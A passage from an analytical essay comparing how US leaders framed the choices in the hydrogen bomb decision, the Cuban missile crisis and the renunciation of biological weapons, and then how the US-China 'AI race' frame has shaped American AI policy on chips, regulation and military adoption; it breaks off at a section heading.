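Strauss believed Truman had acted just in time. If the Americans had waited for a Soviet test before starting, he wrote, they might not have had time to catch up. York tested this claim by comparing what happened with two imaginary histories. In both, the United States gives up the Super in 1950 but keeps improving its fission bombs. The Soviets ignore this restraint and in August 1953 test a bomb that gets part of its energy from fusion, as they did in reality. The Americans then start a crash programme.

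| | What happened | York's most probable alternative | York's worst plausible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| First American superbomb test | November 1952 | Between September 1955 and April 1956 | Between September 1955 and April 1956 |
| First Soviet superbomb test | November 1955 | 1957 or 1958 | November 1955 |
| American position | Three years ahead | Ahead by at least nine months or so | Between two months ahead and five months behind |

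York expected the Soviets to take longer in the most probable case because they would have had no American test to learn from. The actual test in 1952 showed them that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have given them clues to how it worked. Even in the worst case, a delay of a few months would have mattered little, because building a large number of weapons after a first test usually takes years. The United States also had far more fission bombs than the Soviet Union. In November 1952 it tested a 500-kiloton fission bomb, with nearly forty times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb and probably more than that of the Soviet bomb of August 1953.

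York, unlike Truman, knew the dates of the Soviet tests, but the central argument was available in 1949. The committee's majority had written that atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation, and the Commission had told Truman that Supers might add little to the area the United States could destroy by 1956.

Bundy found York's case convincing technically but not politically, because a Soviet success would have ruined a president who had held back alone. A president who had offered a ban would have been in a stronger position. Dean had suggested that if Moscow refused to talk, the government could publish an account of its efforts to negotiate. The government could then have built the bomb with a better explanation.

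### Would Stalin have agreed?

Truman was probably not offered a real choice. York found that the United States and the Soviet Union both gave the hydrogen bomb high priority at about the same time, in late 1949 or early 1950, after studying it seriously for some years. Bundy saw no sign that Stalin hesitated. Soviet scientists knew about the idea from their own work and from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos.

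Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, thought nothing would have dissuaded Stalin. In memoirs published in 1990, he wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen an American decision to abandon or suspend work as either a trick or a sign of weakness, and would have pressed on either way. Sakharov was then a young physicist with no part in Stalin's decisions, but he knew the programme from inside. His judgement counts heavily against the majority's hope of leading by example. It counts less against a mutual ban, because the Soviets would have got something in return for stopping, since the United States, which was ahead, would have had to stop too.

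A ban would also have had to define what it banned. The Americans were already planning to test "boosters", fission bombs that use a little hydrogen fuel to make them more efficient, and the General Advisory Committee strongly favoured this work. A ban on every detectable thermonuclear reaction could have stopped those tests too. A ban on only the largest explosions might have let the Soviets test their bomb of August 1953 and learn from it. Bundy does not discuss this problem, which negotiators might have solved by limiting the size of explosions.

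The case for proposing a ban holds even if the proposal was unlikely to succeed. The United States first tested a Super on 1 November 1952, 33 months after Truman's decision, and for most of that time it could have proposed a ban without delaying its research. If Stalin had refused, the United States would have lost very little. If he had accepted and then cheated, a Soviet test would probably have revealed it, and on York's estimates the United States could have caught up before the Soviets had many of the weapons.

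The missing option therefore counts as available at the time. A small change to history, such as the acceptance of Dennison's advice about the staff, would have been enough for Truman to see it properly. It is much less likely that the offer would have prevented anyone from building the hydrogen bomb, and Bundy did not claim that it would have. He wanted to explain "why men did not even make the attempt", and the way officials posed the question is a large part of the explanation.

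### The last chance, in 1952

A ban could keep hydrogen bombs from existing only if both sides agreed to it before either had tested one. Vannevar Bush saw this in early 1952 and privately urged the government to postpone the first American test. His appeal reached Acheson, who would not try to change a plan that by then had technical success and political support. Nobody asked Truman to delay the test for the sake of a ban. Some people did suggest waiting until after the presidential election, which was three days after the test, but Truman thought that would let politics affect national security.

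The pressure inside the government was to go faster. In *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program* (1952), Acting Secretary of Defense Foster called for a broader effort because the weapon now looked likely to work. He wrote that "we can only assume" that the Russians might be as far along as the Americans. He attached the Joint Chiefs' memorandum of November 1949, so its argument against unilateral restraint was still in use more than two years later.

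Bush's proposal was harder to accept than the Fermi-Rabi pledge would have been. In 1949 the United States would have been offering to give up a weapon that it did not know how to make. By 1952 Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had found a promising design, and postponing the test meant giving up a lead that the Americans believed might be very small.

### How NSC-68 arranged the alternatives

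The review that Lilienthal had won as a concession produced one of the best-known documents of the Cold War. Truman's directive of 31 January 1950 told the Secretaries of State and Defense to re-examine the country's objectives in peace and war, given the Soviet Union's fission bombs and the possibility that it would develop hydrogen bombs. Lilienthal had wanted this review done before any decision on the Super. Acheson liked the idea but thought there was no time to wait, so the government began work on the weapon before examining what it was for.

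The result was the National Security Council's *NSC 68* (1950), which a group led by Kennan's successor, Paul Nitze, finished in April. It set out four courses of action: continuing current policies, isolation, war, and a rapid build-up of political, economic and military strength. The table of contents calls the build-up "the remaining course of action", as though the reader had already ruled out the others. War and isolation were easy to rule out, because the drafters had already described war as a last resort and isolation would have meant abandoning the allies on whom their strategy depended. In practice, they were comparing the existing programmes with larger ones.

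The drafters discussed negotiation as something that might accompany the four courses of action, not as a separate course. They considered only one kind of nuclear agreement in detail, the complete system of control that the United States had been proposing since 1946. It required an international authority to own the dangerous facilities and inspectors to have free access to the whole Soviet Union. The drafters argued that the Soviet system could not survive such openness in its existing form, so agreement was impossible until Soviet policy changed drastically, and that only greater Western strength could bring about that change. The argument is reasonable if complete control is the only kind worth having, but the drafters did not examine a partial agreement that needed no inspectors.

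The drafters came close to a reason for considering an agreement on hydrogen bombs. They noted that a country that broke a control agreement could now produce atomic weapons sooner than experts had expected in 1946, but that hydrogen bombs might be an exception. Neither side had yet made a hydrogen bomb, so this was the one area in which an agreement might still have given plenty of warning. The drafters did not pursue the exception. They concluded that the United States should produce and stockpile hydrogen bombs if they proved feasible and added significantly to its strength, which answered the question that the committee of three had put off in January.

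NSC-68 aimed to do more than win a race in nuclear weapons. It also called for the United States and its allies to depend less on atomic bombs and to build up their armies, navies and air forces, much as Conant had wanted when he opposed the Super. It is hard to say how much the paper's arrangement of the alternatives contributed to the build-up that followed. The Korean War began in June 1950, about ten weeks after NSC-68 was finished, and would have given Truman a strong reason to spend more on defence even if the paper had listed a fifth option.

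## When did a different question lead to restraint?

The American decisions described so far all ended in a build-up or a crash programme. If leaders under threat always escalate, the question they ask may make no difference. A fair test therefore also needs cases in which leaders felt threatened but held back, as President Kennedy did over Cuba in October 1962 and President Nixon did over biological weapons in 1969.

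### Five versions of an attack

On the morning of 16 October 1962, Kennedy learned that an American spy plane had photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba. He called in a group of advisers, later known as ExComm, and secretly taped their first meeting. In the JFK Library's transcript, *President Kennedy's appointments, October 16, 1962*, Secretary of State Dean Rusk begins by saying they must "set in motion a chain of events that will eliminate this base". The others took that as the goal and discussed how to reach it.

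Rusk thought the United States could either strike suddenly or warn its allies and Khrushchev and build up the crisis until the other side thought seriously about giving in. The second option got little support. Treasury Secretary Douglas Dillon thought a public warning would push the Soviets into promising to retaliate. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, expected the allies to reply that they had lived with Soviet missiles for years. Vice President Johnson said the choice was to take the base out or talk about it, and that he would take it out.

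Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara then offered two "foundations for our further thinking", both about an air strike. He said a strike had to come before the missiles were ready to fire, which gave everyone a deadline. It also had to hit airfields, aircraft and possible nuclear stores as well as the missiles, so even the smallest attack would be large.

Kennedy summed up the choices as a strike on the three missile bases, a wider strike that included the airfields and anti-aircraft missiles, or both with a blockade. He also raised the question of how much to consult the allies, and his brother Robert, the attorney general, added invasion to the list. Every course of action on it involved bombing Cuba. "We're certainly going to do number one," Kennedy said, meaning the strike on the missiles. Bundy had to ask whether Kennedy had definitely ruled out a political approach.

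The advisers then divided up the work. According to Naftali and Zelikow's *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*, the Pentagon was to analyse a quick air strike, possibly followed by an invasion. The State Department was to study how to act promptly against the missiles without surprising the allies and losing their support. Neither department was assigned to work out what might persuade Khrushchev to take the missiles home. The military had drawn up plans for attacking or blockading Cuba before the crisis began, so those options were easy to describe in detail, but nobody had a plan for a settlement.

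### How the blockade became an alternative

The blockade was first suggested as a step to follow the planned bombing. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted a blockade to keep the Soviets from replacing the missiles that the bombing would destroy. By that evening, McNamara was proposing it as an alternative to the bombing.

During the Cuban missile crisis, a question from Bundy helped lead to restraint. He asked how gravely the missiles would change the strategic balance, according to the JFK Library's evening meeting transcript, *Off the Record Meeting on Cuba*. McNamara replied that the Joint Chiefs thought the change substantial, but his own view was "not at all". Kennedy partly agreed, since the Soviets could already blow up the United States. But he had publicly said he would not allow such weapons in Cuba, and he joked that last month he should have said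 "that we don't care".

Some of the advisers stayed on after Kennedy left, and McNamara asked what kind of problem the missiles were, if not a military one. He called them a "domestic, political problem". The administration had said it would act if Cuba became able to attack the United States, but it had not said it would bomb anything, so the question was what would count as acting. McNamara proposed watching Cuba round the clock, searching every ship for weapons, and warning Khrushchev that any sign of a launch would bring a full nuclear strike on the Soviet Union. He admitted that this option did not look very acceptable, but suggested that the others would look worse once the advisers worked on them.

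According to *Coercive Diplomacy*, a study of the crisis, the blockade was mentioned only briefly on Tuesday, and McNamara developed it on Wednesday. But the tape shows that he had most of the package worked out on Tuesday evening, less than nine hours after the first meeting began. Kennedy also deserves some credit because, according to the same study, he encouraged his advisers to look for other ideas when the choice seemed to be between an air strike and doing nothing.

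That evening McNamara also asked what would happen next. He did not know "what kind of a world we live in" after the United States had attacked Cuba, and he pressed for a written account of the consequences of each course. He was sure that Khrushchev would have to respond somehow, and wanted to know where. Under Secretary of State George Ball thought a surprise attack would resemble Pearl Harbor and would start the trouble rather than end it. The advisers, who had mostly treated the missiles as targets that morning, were now also considering what the Soviets might do.

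This was an improvement, but the comparison was not even-handed. Bundy saw at once that the navy would have to shoot at any ship that refused to stop, and Ball wondered whether a blockade might draw the country in deeper than an attack would. An analysis of the recordings, *Turn-Taking and Geopolitics in the Making of Decisions* (2012), found that Kennedy could choose the blockade only because ExComm suppressed talk of its dangers. If the advisers had examined the blockade as harshly as the air strike, they might have rejected both.

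Fear of retaliation is another possible explanation for the choice. *At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021) examines it by tracing the thinking of ExComm's main members up to the decision on 20 October. The tapes give it some support. On the first morning, before he had reframed the problem, McNamara said he would strongly advise against an air attack if he saw a warhead beside a launcher that could fire it. But the two explanations overlap, because a leader has to estimate the chance of retaliation when asking what would happen after an attack, and has no reason to when asking only how to destroy a missile base.

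### A run of yes-or-no choices

Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, described the model that most analysts use, often without noticing, to explain what governments do. In this model, a nation has one set of goals, one set of alternatives and one estimate of each alternative's consequences, and it picks the alternative that best serves its goals. He thought the model left out a great deal, because organisations follow routines and officials bargain with each other.

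Paul Anderson's 1983 study *Decision Making by Objection and the Cuban Missile Crisis* compared the textbook account with the records of the meetings. He found that ExComm mostly considered one course of action at a time and accepted or rejected it. The courses usually did not compete, so accepting one did not rule out the next. Members often discovered their goals by objecting to a proposal, and they cared more about avoiding failure than achieving success.

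The tapes contain clear examples. Near the end of the evening meeting, Bundy mentioned a list of sabotage operations against Cuba and asked whether Kennedy approved. Kennedy turned down mining the sea, and Bundy concluded that the operations inside Cuba could go ahead. The exchange took about a minute, and nobody compared sabotage with alternatives or asked how it would affect Khrushchev. Ball's remark about Pearl Harbor fits Anderson's account of goals. Nobody had listed avoiding the appearance of aggression as an aim at the start of the day, and it emerged as an objection to a surprise attack.

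But the advisers also compared rival plans. McNamara laid out political, intermediate and military courses of action. The Office of the Historian's *October 1962*, the State Department's list of documents from that month, includes separate papers on a limited air strike ("Plan I") and a blockade ("Option II"). The big choice of that first week therefore looks more like the textbook account of decision-making, in which people compare options, than the many small choices around it.

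Anderson's evidence may also have exaggerated the pattern. He worked before the tapes were available and described the ExComm minutes as "essentially transcripts of the meetings". *Minutes of History* (Gibson, 2022) compared tapes of four National Security Council meetings, three under Kennedy and one under Nixon, with the minutes. The note-takers had dropped some remarks, rephrased others and sometimes added words that nobody had said. Because they had to leave things out, they could also leave out disagreement. Minutes written this way may well keep the proposal and the decision but lose the half-formed alternatives, which would make the choices look more like a series of yeses and noes. The earliest ExComm minutes that Gibson could safely attribute to Bromley Smith, who wrote many of the council's minutes, are from 25 October, three days after Kennedy announced the blockade, so Smith's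 minutes are also of little use for studying the first week.

If Anderson was broadly right, the order of proposals matters a great deal, because a group that accepts the first one nobody can fault may never consider a better one. On 16 October the first proposal was an air strike, and objections to it kept the search for alternatives going.

### What would let Khrushchev withdraw?

The blockade could keep new missiles out of Cuba but could not remove those already there. Unless he attacked them, Kennedy needed Khrushchev to withdraw them, so he had to ask what would make that possible. Khrushchev gave the first answer in a private letter on 26 October. According to the editor's notes to the *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts*, the letter vaguely proposed withdrawing the missiles in return for an American pledge not to invade. The next day he publicly added a demand that the United States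 remove its missiles from Turkey.

Kennedy had heard about the missiles in Turkey on the first morning, when McNamara put their number at about fifteen. That evening, trying to understand Khrushchev's motives, he said it was as if the United States had suddenly put missiles in Turkey, which would be "goddam dangerous". "Well, we did, Mr. President," someone answered, probably Bundy. So ExComm knew from the start what it could offer in a bargain. But as long as the question was how to get rid of the Cuban missiles, the Turkish ones helped only to explain Khrushchev's motives.

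On 27 October, Kennedy and his advisers answered the same question differently. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, argued that Khrushchev needed to be able to say he had saved Cuba from invasion, which a pledge not to invade would let him do. Thompson opposed also offering to remove the American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy thought most of the world would consider that trade fair and did not want to go to war over missiles of little military value. That evening Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the missiles in Turkey would be gone within a few months, provided the Soviets kept that part of the deal secret. The president had told only a few members of ExComm about this offer.

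The next day, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles. He may have decided before he heard about the offer, because he already feared an American invasion and a nuclear war. The private assurance made it easier for him to back down, but it is hard to show that he would have refused without it. The Arms Control Association's *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later* describes how the crisis continued for several more weeks, with arguments over Soviet bombers in Cuba and whether inspectors could check that the missiles were gone.

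Keeping the Turkey trade secret also distorted what later leaders could learn. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* describes how Kennedy's former officials still claimed victory in the memoirs they published from the 1970s onward. Readers who did not know about the trade could easily conclude that Khrushchev had simply given way to firmness.

### What were biological weapons for?

The United States began its biological weapons programme during the Second World War, when officials feared that Germany and Japan might use such weapons. In 1961 McNamara asked the Joint Chiefs to plan an adequate biological and chemical deterrent, and the programme grew. Both times, officials asked what the United States needed in response to weapons an enemy might have.

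By 1969 the programme had become a political burden. Thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah the year before, apparently from nerve gas, and critics were attacking the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Secretary of Defense Melvin Laird asked for a review. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, ordered one on 28 May in National Security Study Memorandum 59. He asked about the threat from other countries, but also how useful chemical and biological weapons were, when the United States might use them, and how its policy affected its foreign relations.

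When officials asked what biological weapons were useful for, they found little. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, the wind may carry them the wrong way, and a disease can spread far beyond its target. The United States could also answer any attack with nuclear weapons. Officials had these objections even though American trials in the Pacific had suggested that germs could infect people over a huge area. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who advised Kissinger, thought this power was a reason to give the weapons up. Such a cheap and powerful weapon would help weak countries more than a country that already had a nuclear arsenal, so the United States had an interest in discouraging everyone from developing it.

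In broad terms, Nixon had four options:

1. Keep both lethal weapons and ones meant only to make people ill.
2. Keep only the second kind.
3. Give up the stockpile but continue research on weapons.
4. Limit the whole programme to defence.

The Joint Chiefs wanted to keep an offensive capability, partly to deter others. Laird, the State Department, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the president's science advisers were willing to end it. On 25 November 1969 Nixon chose the fourth option. He renounced biological warfare, even in retaliation, and said the government would dispose of its stocks. William Safire, his speechwriter, recalled him saying more bluntly in private, "We'll never use the damn germs." Nixon also supported a British proposal for a treaty.

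### The Soviet programme

In March 1971 Moscow stopped insisting on a single treaty for both chemical and biological weapons and accepted a separate one on biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the truth only in 1992.

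Nixon's decision did not depend on Soviet good behaviour, although a supporter of the race frame could fairly point out that one side stopped and the other sped up. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the Soviet Union was certain to keep its biological weapons, that an attack with them would do 1,000 units of harm to the United States, and that American nuclear weapons held the chance of an attack to 1 per cent. If American biological weapons would have lowered that chance to 0.9 per cent, they would have prevented 1 unit of expected harm. If keeping them would have caused 5 units, through accidents and by encouraging other countries to acquire them, the United States was better off without them even though its rival cheated. They would have been worth keeping only if they cut the chance of an attack by more than half, to below 0.5 per cent. The argument therefore depends on how much a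 second kind of deterrent adds to the first.

Keeping the American biological weapons would probably not have stopped the Soviet programme either. It went back to the 1920s and had continued throughout the years when the United States had such weapons. Soviet leaders also assumed that the Americans would cheat, so a larger American programme would have confirmed what they already believed.

The Soviet record counts more heavily against the treaty. The ban gave Western governments a reason to relax, but without inspections Soviet officials had little reason to fear discovery. American officials could accept such a treaty partly because they thought biological weapons were of little use to the United States. Soviet planners saw more use for them, and American intelligence knew too little about the Soviet programme in 1969 to notice. If American officials had also asked what use the Soviet Union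 might have for the weapons, Nixon would probably still have renounced them, but he might have asked for more in return or spent more on watching for violations.

### What else was different?

| Decision | Time available | Who was in the room | Were the rival's choices treated as open? | Was the weapon or attack wanted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1941–45 | Years, during a war | Project leaders and a few senior officials | Rarely, even after Germany had ceased to be a threat | Yes, to win the war |
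| Missile build-up, 1957–61 | Years | Mainly the Air Force, the CIA and RAND | No, analysts assumed the Soviets would build all they could | Yes, by the Air Force |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Four months | Three advisers at the end, without Fermi or Rabi | No, except in the Fermi-Rabi proposal | Yes, by the Joint Chiefs, though not by the scientific advisers |
| Cuba, 1962 | Six days to the announcement of the blockade | Civilian and military leaders, with specialists on the Soviet Union | Increasingly, from the first evening | Yes, the Joint Chiefs wanted a large air strike |
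| Biological weapons, 1969 | Six months | Defence, diplomatic, arms control and scientific officials | Only partly, but the case did not depend on them | Only by the Joint Chiefs |

The amount of time available does not separate the two groups, since Truman had four months and Kennedy had six days. But Kennedy had enough time to change his mind. If he had needed to decide at the end of the first morning, he would probably have bombed the missile sites. He could wait because of an estimate that the missiles could take two weeks to become fully operational, and because the crisis was secret. He went on a campaign trip to Connecticut that Wednesday, and on Thursday he was still keeping to his public schedule to hide the crisis, according to *Thursday, October 18, 1962*, from the published edition of his recordings. In the hydrogen bomb decision, by contrast, secrecy had kept out the people who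 might have developed another option.

The mix of people probably helped. On the first day Kennedy let two former ambassadors to Moscow, Thompson and Charles Bohlen, into the secret, and Thompson later argued in person about what Khrushchev needed. Truman's committee had nobody to argue for the Fermi-Rabi pledge. But Kennedy also chose whom to listen to. After the failed invasion at the Bay of Pigs he had reason to distrust confident military advice, and he told the evening meeting not to "let the Chiefs knock us out on this one". A president without that experience might have ordered the strike after hearing the same advisers.

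The decision over Cuba also differed from decisions to build a new bomb or a thousand missiles. An air strike would have killed Soviet soldiers within minutes, and everyone could picture the war that might follow. The dangers of the new weapons lay years away, and no single decision seemed to cause them. Leaders may simply be more careful when the harm from escalation is immediate. Khrushchev had good reason to accept a way out, because the United States had a much stronger nuclear force and the confrontation was close to its coast.

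The best comparison for the biological weapons decision is the chemical weapons decision from the same review. In the same months, and with many of the same people present, Nixon's officials also asked what chemical weapons were for. The military valued them as a battlefield deterrent, and Nixon kept them, promising only that the United States would not use them first. The same question led him to give up biological weapons but keep chemical ones, and the main difference was that his advisers thought chemical weapons were more useful. Leaders who ask what a weapon is for may discover that they do not need it. In 1949 the General Advisory Committee had likewise judged the hydrogen bomb unnecessary, but the Joint Chiefs wanted it and Truman agreed with them.

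## How has competition over AI been framed, and which options has that pushed aside?

In 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff could say what they wanted a hydrogen bomb for, but Americans who say their country must win an AI race have meant several different things by winning. They have also used the race frame to defend opposite policies.

### From a Chinese plan to "global dominance"

The language of competition over AI predates the fear of China. Among more than 4,000 English-language articles in Reuters, Defense One and Foreign Affairs, the number presenting AI as some kind of competition grew between 2012 and 2019, though their share of all AI coverage peaked in 2015. The competition could be an arms race or a battle for talent. The Americans who most often used this language to call for change came from the technology industry, the Senate and the Defense Department.

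According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American fears of losing an AI race to China began in 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should concern all Americans". It recommended a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

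In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, published in The Cairo Review, Paul Triolo describes how the question behind the policy had shifted from how to prevent anyone from misusing advanced AI to a concern that China might misuse it or be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. The focus on China leads mainly to ways of speeding up the United States and slowing down China, whereas the earlier question could lead to tests and rules for American companies.

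President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and revoked President Biden's order requiring AI companies to report basic safety information. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) describe the race with China as central to what followed. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", begins with the statement that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI.

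Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth applied the same idea to the armed forces on 9 January 2026. In a memorandum from what is now the Department of War (2026), *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, he wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future "and therefore speed wins". He also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. The armed forces are to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by law, and the barriers Hegseth listed include testing and certification.

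The memorandum deals at length with the question "How fast can we?" Comparing two risks requires some estimate of each, but Hegseth gave neither. He also did not name the rival or explain how close it was, though that information may be in the classified annexes. He told officials to focus their monthly reports on how quickly they put systems into use, so an official who delays a system to test it will look slow whether or not the test finds a fault.

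### Chips withheld, chips sold

Under Biden, influential officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. This belief implied that the US should above all avoid selling advanced chips to a rival, so the government tightened its export controls again in 2023 and 2024.

Trump's officials still framed AI as a race but changed what counted as winning. David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that winning meant "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". He argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to make its own. By this definition, selling chips to China can count as progress. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes national security experts' anger when the administration resumed sales of Nvidia's H20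 chips to China, around the time it published a plan for beating China. The administration later allowed sales of another capable chip, the H200, under certain conditions.

The race frame can justify both policies, so it doesn't explain the choice between them. That choice probably depended on beliefs about AGI, how success was defined, and the interests of companies such as Nvidia, which also said that America wins by sharing its technology. Belief in a race did not rule out all regulation either, since Biden's officials had required safety reports while trying to stay ahead. But in the argument over chips, both sides assumed that the purpose was to beat China. Someone who wanted to trade chips for an agreement on safety would first have had to dispute that purpose.

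### Who promoted the race?

The Transformer article draws on *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), a paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three co-authors, one of whom wrote the article. The paper traces how technology companies used the race to argue for a wide range of policies. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said the company would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official later concluded this was just a sales pitch. The defence contractors Palantir and Scale AI cited the threat from China in pushing for a larger Pentagon budget for AI, and both won military contracts in the same period. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing a California bill that would have required safety tests, arguing that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025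 comments on the planned AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times, including as a reason to loosen copyright rules.

Other research supports the claim that industry did much to pose the question. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, where the 21 witnesses came overwhelmingly from the technology industry. Leach found that participants used their accounts of AI to argue for particular kinds of regulation and to dismiss others as anything from infeasible to anti-American. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, found similar arguments about American leadership in submissions to the government from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

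Transformer has its own interest in the debate. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that works on global catastrophic risks and so may welcome criticism of arguments against regulation. The foundation also funds the centre where the article's author is a resident journalist. But the article is more believable because it mentions the foundation's close links with Anthropic and traces the Biden administration's belief in a race partly to research organisations the foundation supported, including RAND.

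The companies could have been right despite their interests. The Air Force had an interest in claiming there was a missile gap, which did not exist, but the Joint Chiefs also had an interest in the hydrogen bomb, and the Soviet Union really was building one. Judging the companies' claim requires evidence about China.

### What is China trying to do?

Chinese leaders also describe AI as a competition. Abiri quotes President Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, and calling AI a strategic technology in April 2025. In 2023, Chinese regulators dropped a proposal to license all generative AI services in advance, though they kept strict rules on content. Fear of falling behind therefore seems to weaken regulation in China as well. Abiri acknowledges that the evidence is circumstantial because the government deliberates in private.

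China's planning documents describe a different contest from the one many Americans fear. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) in the AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive national strategy for AI. The initiative mainly aims to spread AI through industry, help the economy and cope with an ageing population. The 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, mentions exploring "development paths for general artificial intelligence" but does not commit the country to any of them. The government has not pooled computing power in one national effort, which a state programme to build AGI would probably require.

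Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment sums up the Chinese Communist Party's approach to AI as asking "what can this technology do for my economic, political and social goals". Nixon's officials asked much the same about biological weapons. China's answer has been to use more AI, so asking what a technology is for doesn't always lead to restraint.

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. The Chinese government could also be leaving its real aims out of its published plans, as the Soviet Union did when it signed a ban on biological weapons while expanding its own weapons programme. However, a crash effort in AI would need enormous data centres. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has only about 7 per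 cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and even its best chips are less energy-efficient.

This compares only two sites, so the gap between the two countries' totals could be larger or smaller. It is also better evidence of China's capacity than of its intentions, because a country that could not buy enough chips would have small data centres even if it wanted to race. Supporters of export controls can reasonably argue that the gap is a reason to keep the controls, while opponents can argue that a country so far ahead has time to be careful.

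The controls may also have changed what China is building. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) studied how often developers copied public software projects for language models to work on them. Around major American policy decisions, weekly copying rose by 0.143 per project among Chinese developers and by 0.012 among American ones. Chinese research also shifted towards methods that need less computing power. Open models appeal to a country that may lose access to foreign technology, because anyone can run and adapt them locally. But the first big controls came only a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which gave developers everywhere a new reason to work on language models, so it is hard to tell how much of the change the controls caused.

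Some Chinese experts object to the race frame because of its effect on debate inside China. At a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, a Chinese participant said that the opening line of the American Action Plan made life very hard for people in China who wanted safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but if it is typical, a question that Americans asked about China also narrowed the options in Beijing.

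In *Beyond the AI Race*, Xiao of Tsinghua University writes that talk of a race leads each side to read the other's precautions as hostile. She especially worries that one country will mistake a failure in the other's AI for a deliberate attack. She thinks a grand agreement is unrealistic and suggests smaller steps, such as exchanges on safety testing, joint exercises and a way to communicate during incidents.

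### What would winning mean?

The serious case for racing rests on a chain of predictions that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. According to this doctrine, AI systems will at some point do most AI research. The country with the best systems will then improve them faster than anyone else, so a small lead will grow. That country will use its systems to invent weapons and defences that no rival can match, perhaps even ones that make a rival's nuclear weapons useless. It will then be able to stop every other country's AI programme.

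Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that a lead of only months could be decisive. He feared that superintelligence would let a dictatorship last indefinitely, so it mattered greatly who built it. He also argued for speed on safety grounds, because a country that is well ahead can pause to make its systems safe, while one that is only just ahead cannot. In his plan, once it was clear that the United States would win, it could offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for rules on who may build such systems. Abiri sums up this way of thinking, which leaves cooperation until after victory, as "win first, tidy up later".

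Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would only hand power to adversaries. In 2024 he proposed that a coalition of democracies build AI quickly and keep advanced chips from its rivals. Countries that became democratic could share the benefits, while the others would face a coalition with superior armed forces. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", a world in which democracies kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

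Sacks said that Biden's order had held back American companies "without asking whether China would do the same". That is a fair objection to rules that slow only one side, much like the Joint Chiefs' objection to giving up the hydrogen bomb unilaterally. As in 1949, it does not apply to rules that both sides accept.

| Who | What counts as winning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, in 2024 | Democracies gain a lasting lead over autocracies | Build quickly with allies and deny chips to rivals |
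| Aschenbrenner | The United States is first to superintelligence | Spend a trillion dollars on computing and energy, then offer China a deal |
| Sacks | The world uses American technology | Sell chips abroad and remove rules at home |
| Hegseth | The armed forces adopt AI faster than any enemy can adapt | Use new models within 30 days and waive requirements |

These aims can conflict, as they do over selling chips to China. Aschenbrenner's view implies that selling them gives away what matters most, while Sacks's implies that withholding them creates a competitor to Nvidia. White House advisers also disagreed with Aschenbrenner about whether AGI was close. If a government tells its staff to win without specifying which race it means, it can't judge whether it is winning.

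### Is there a finish line?

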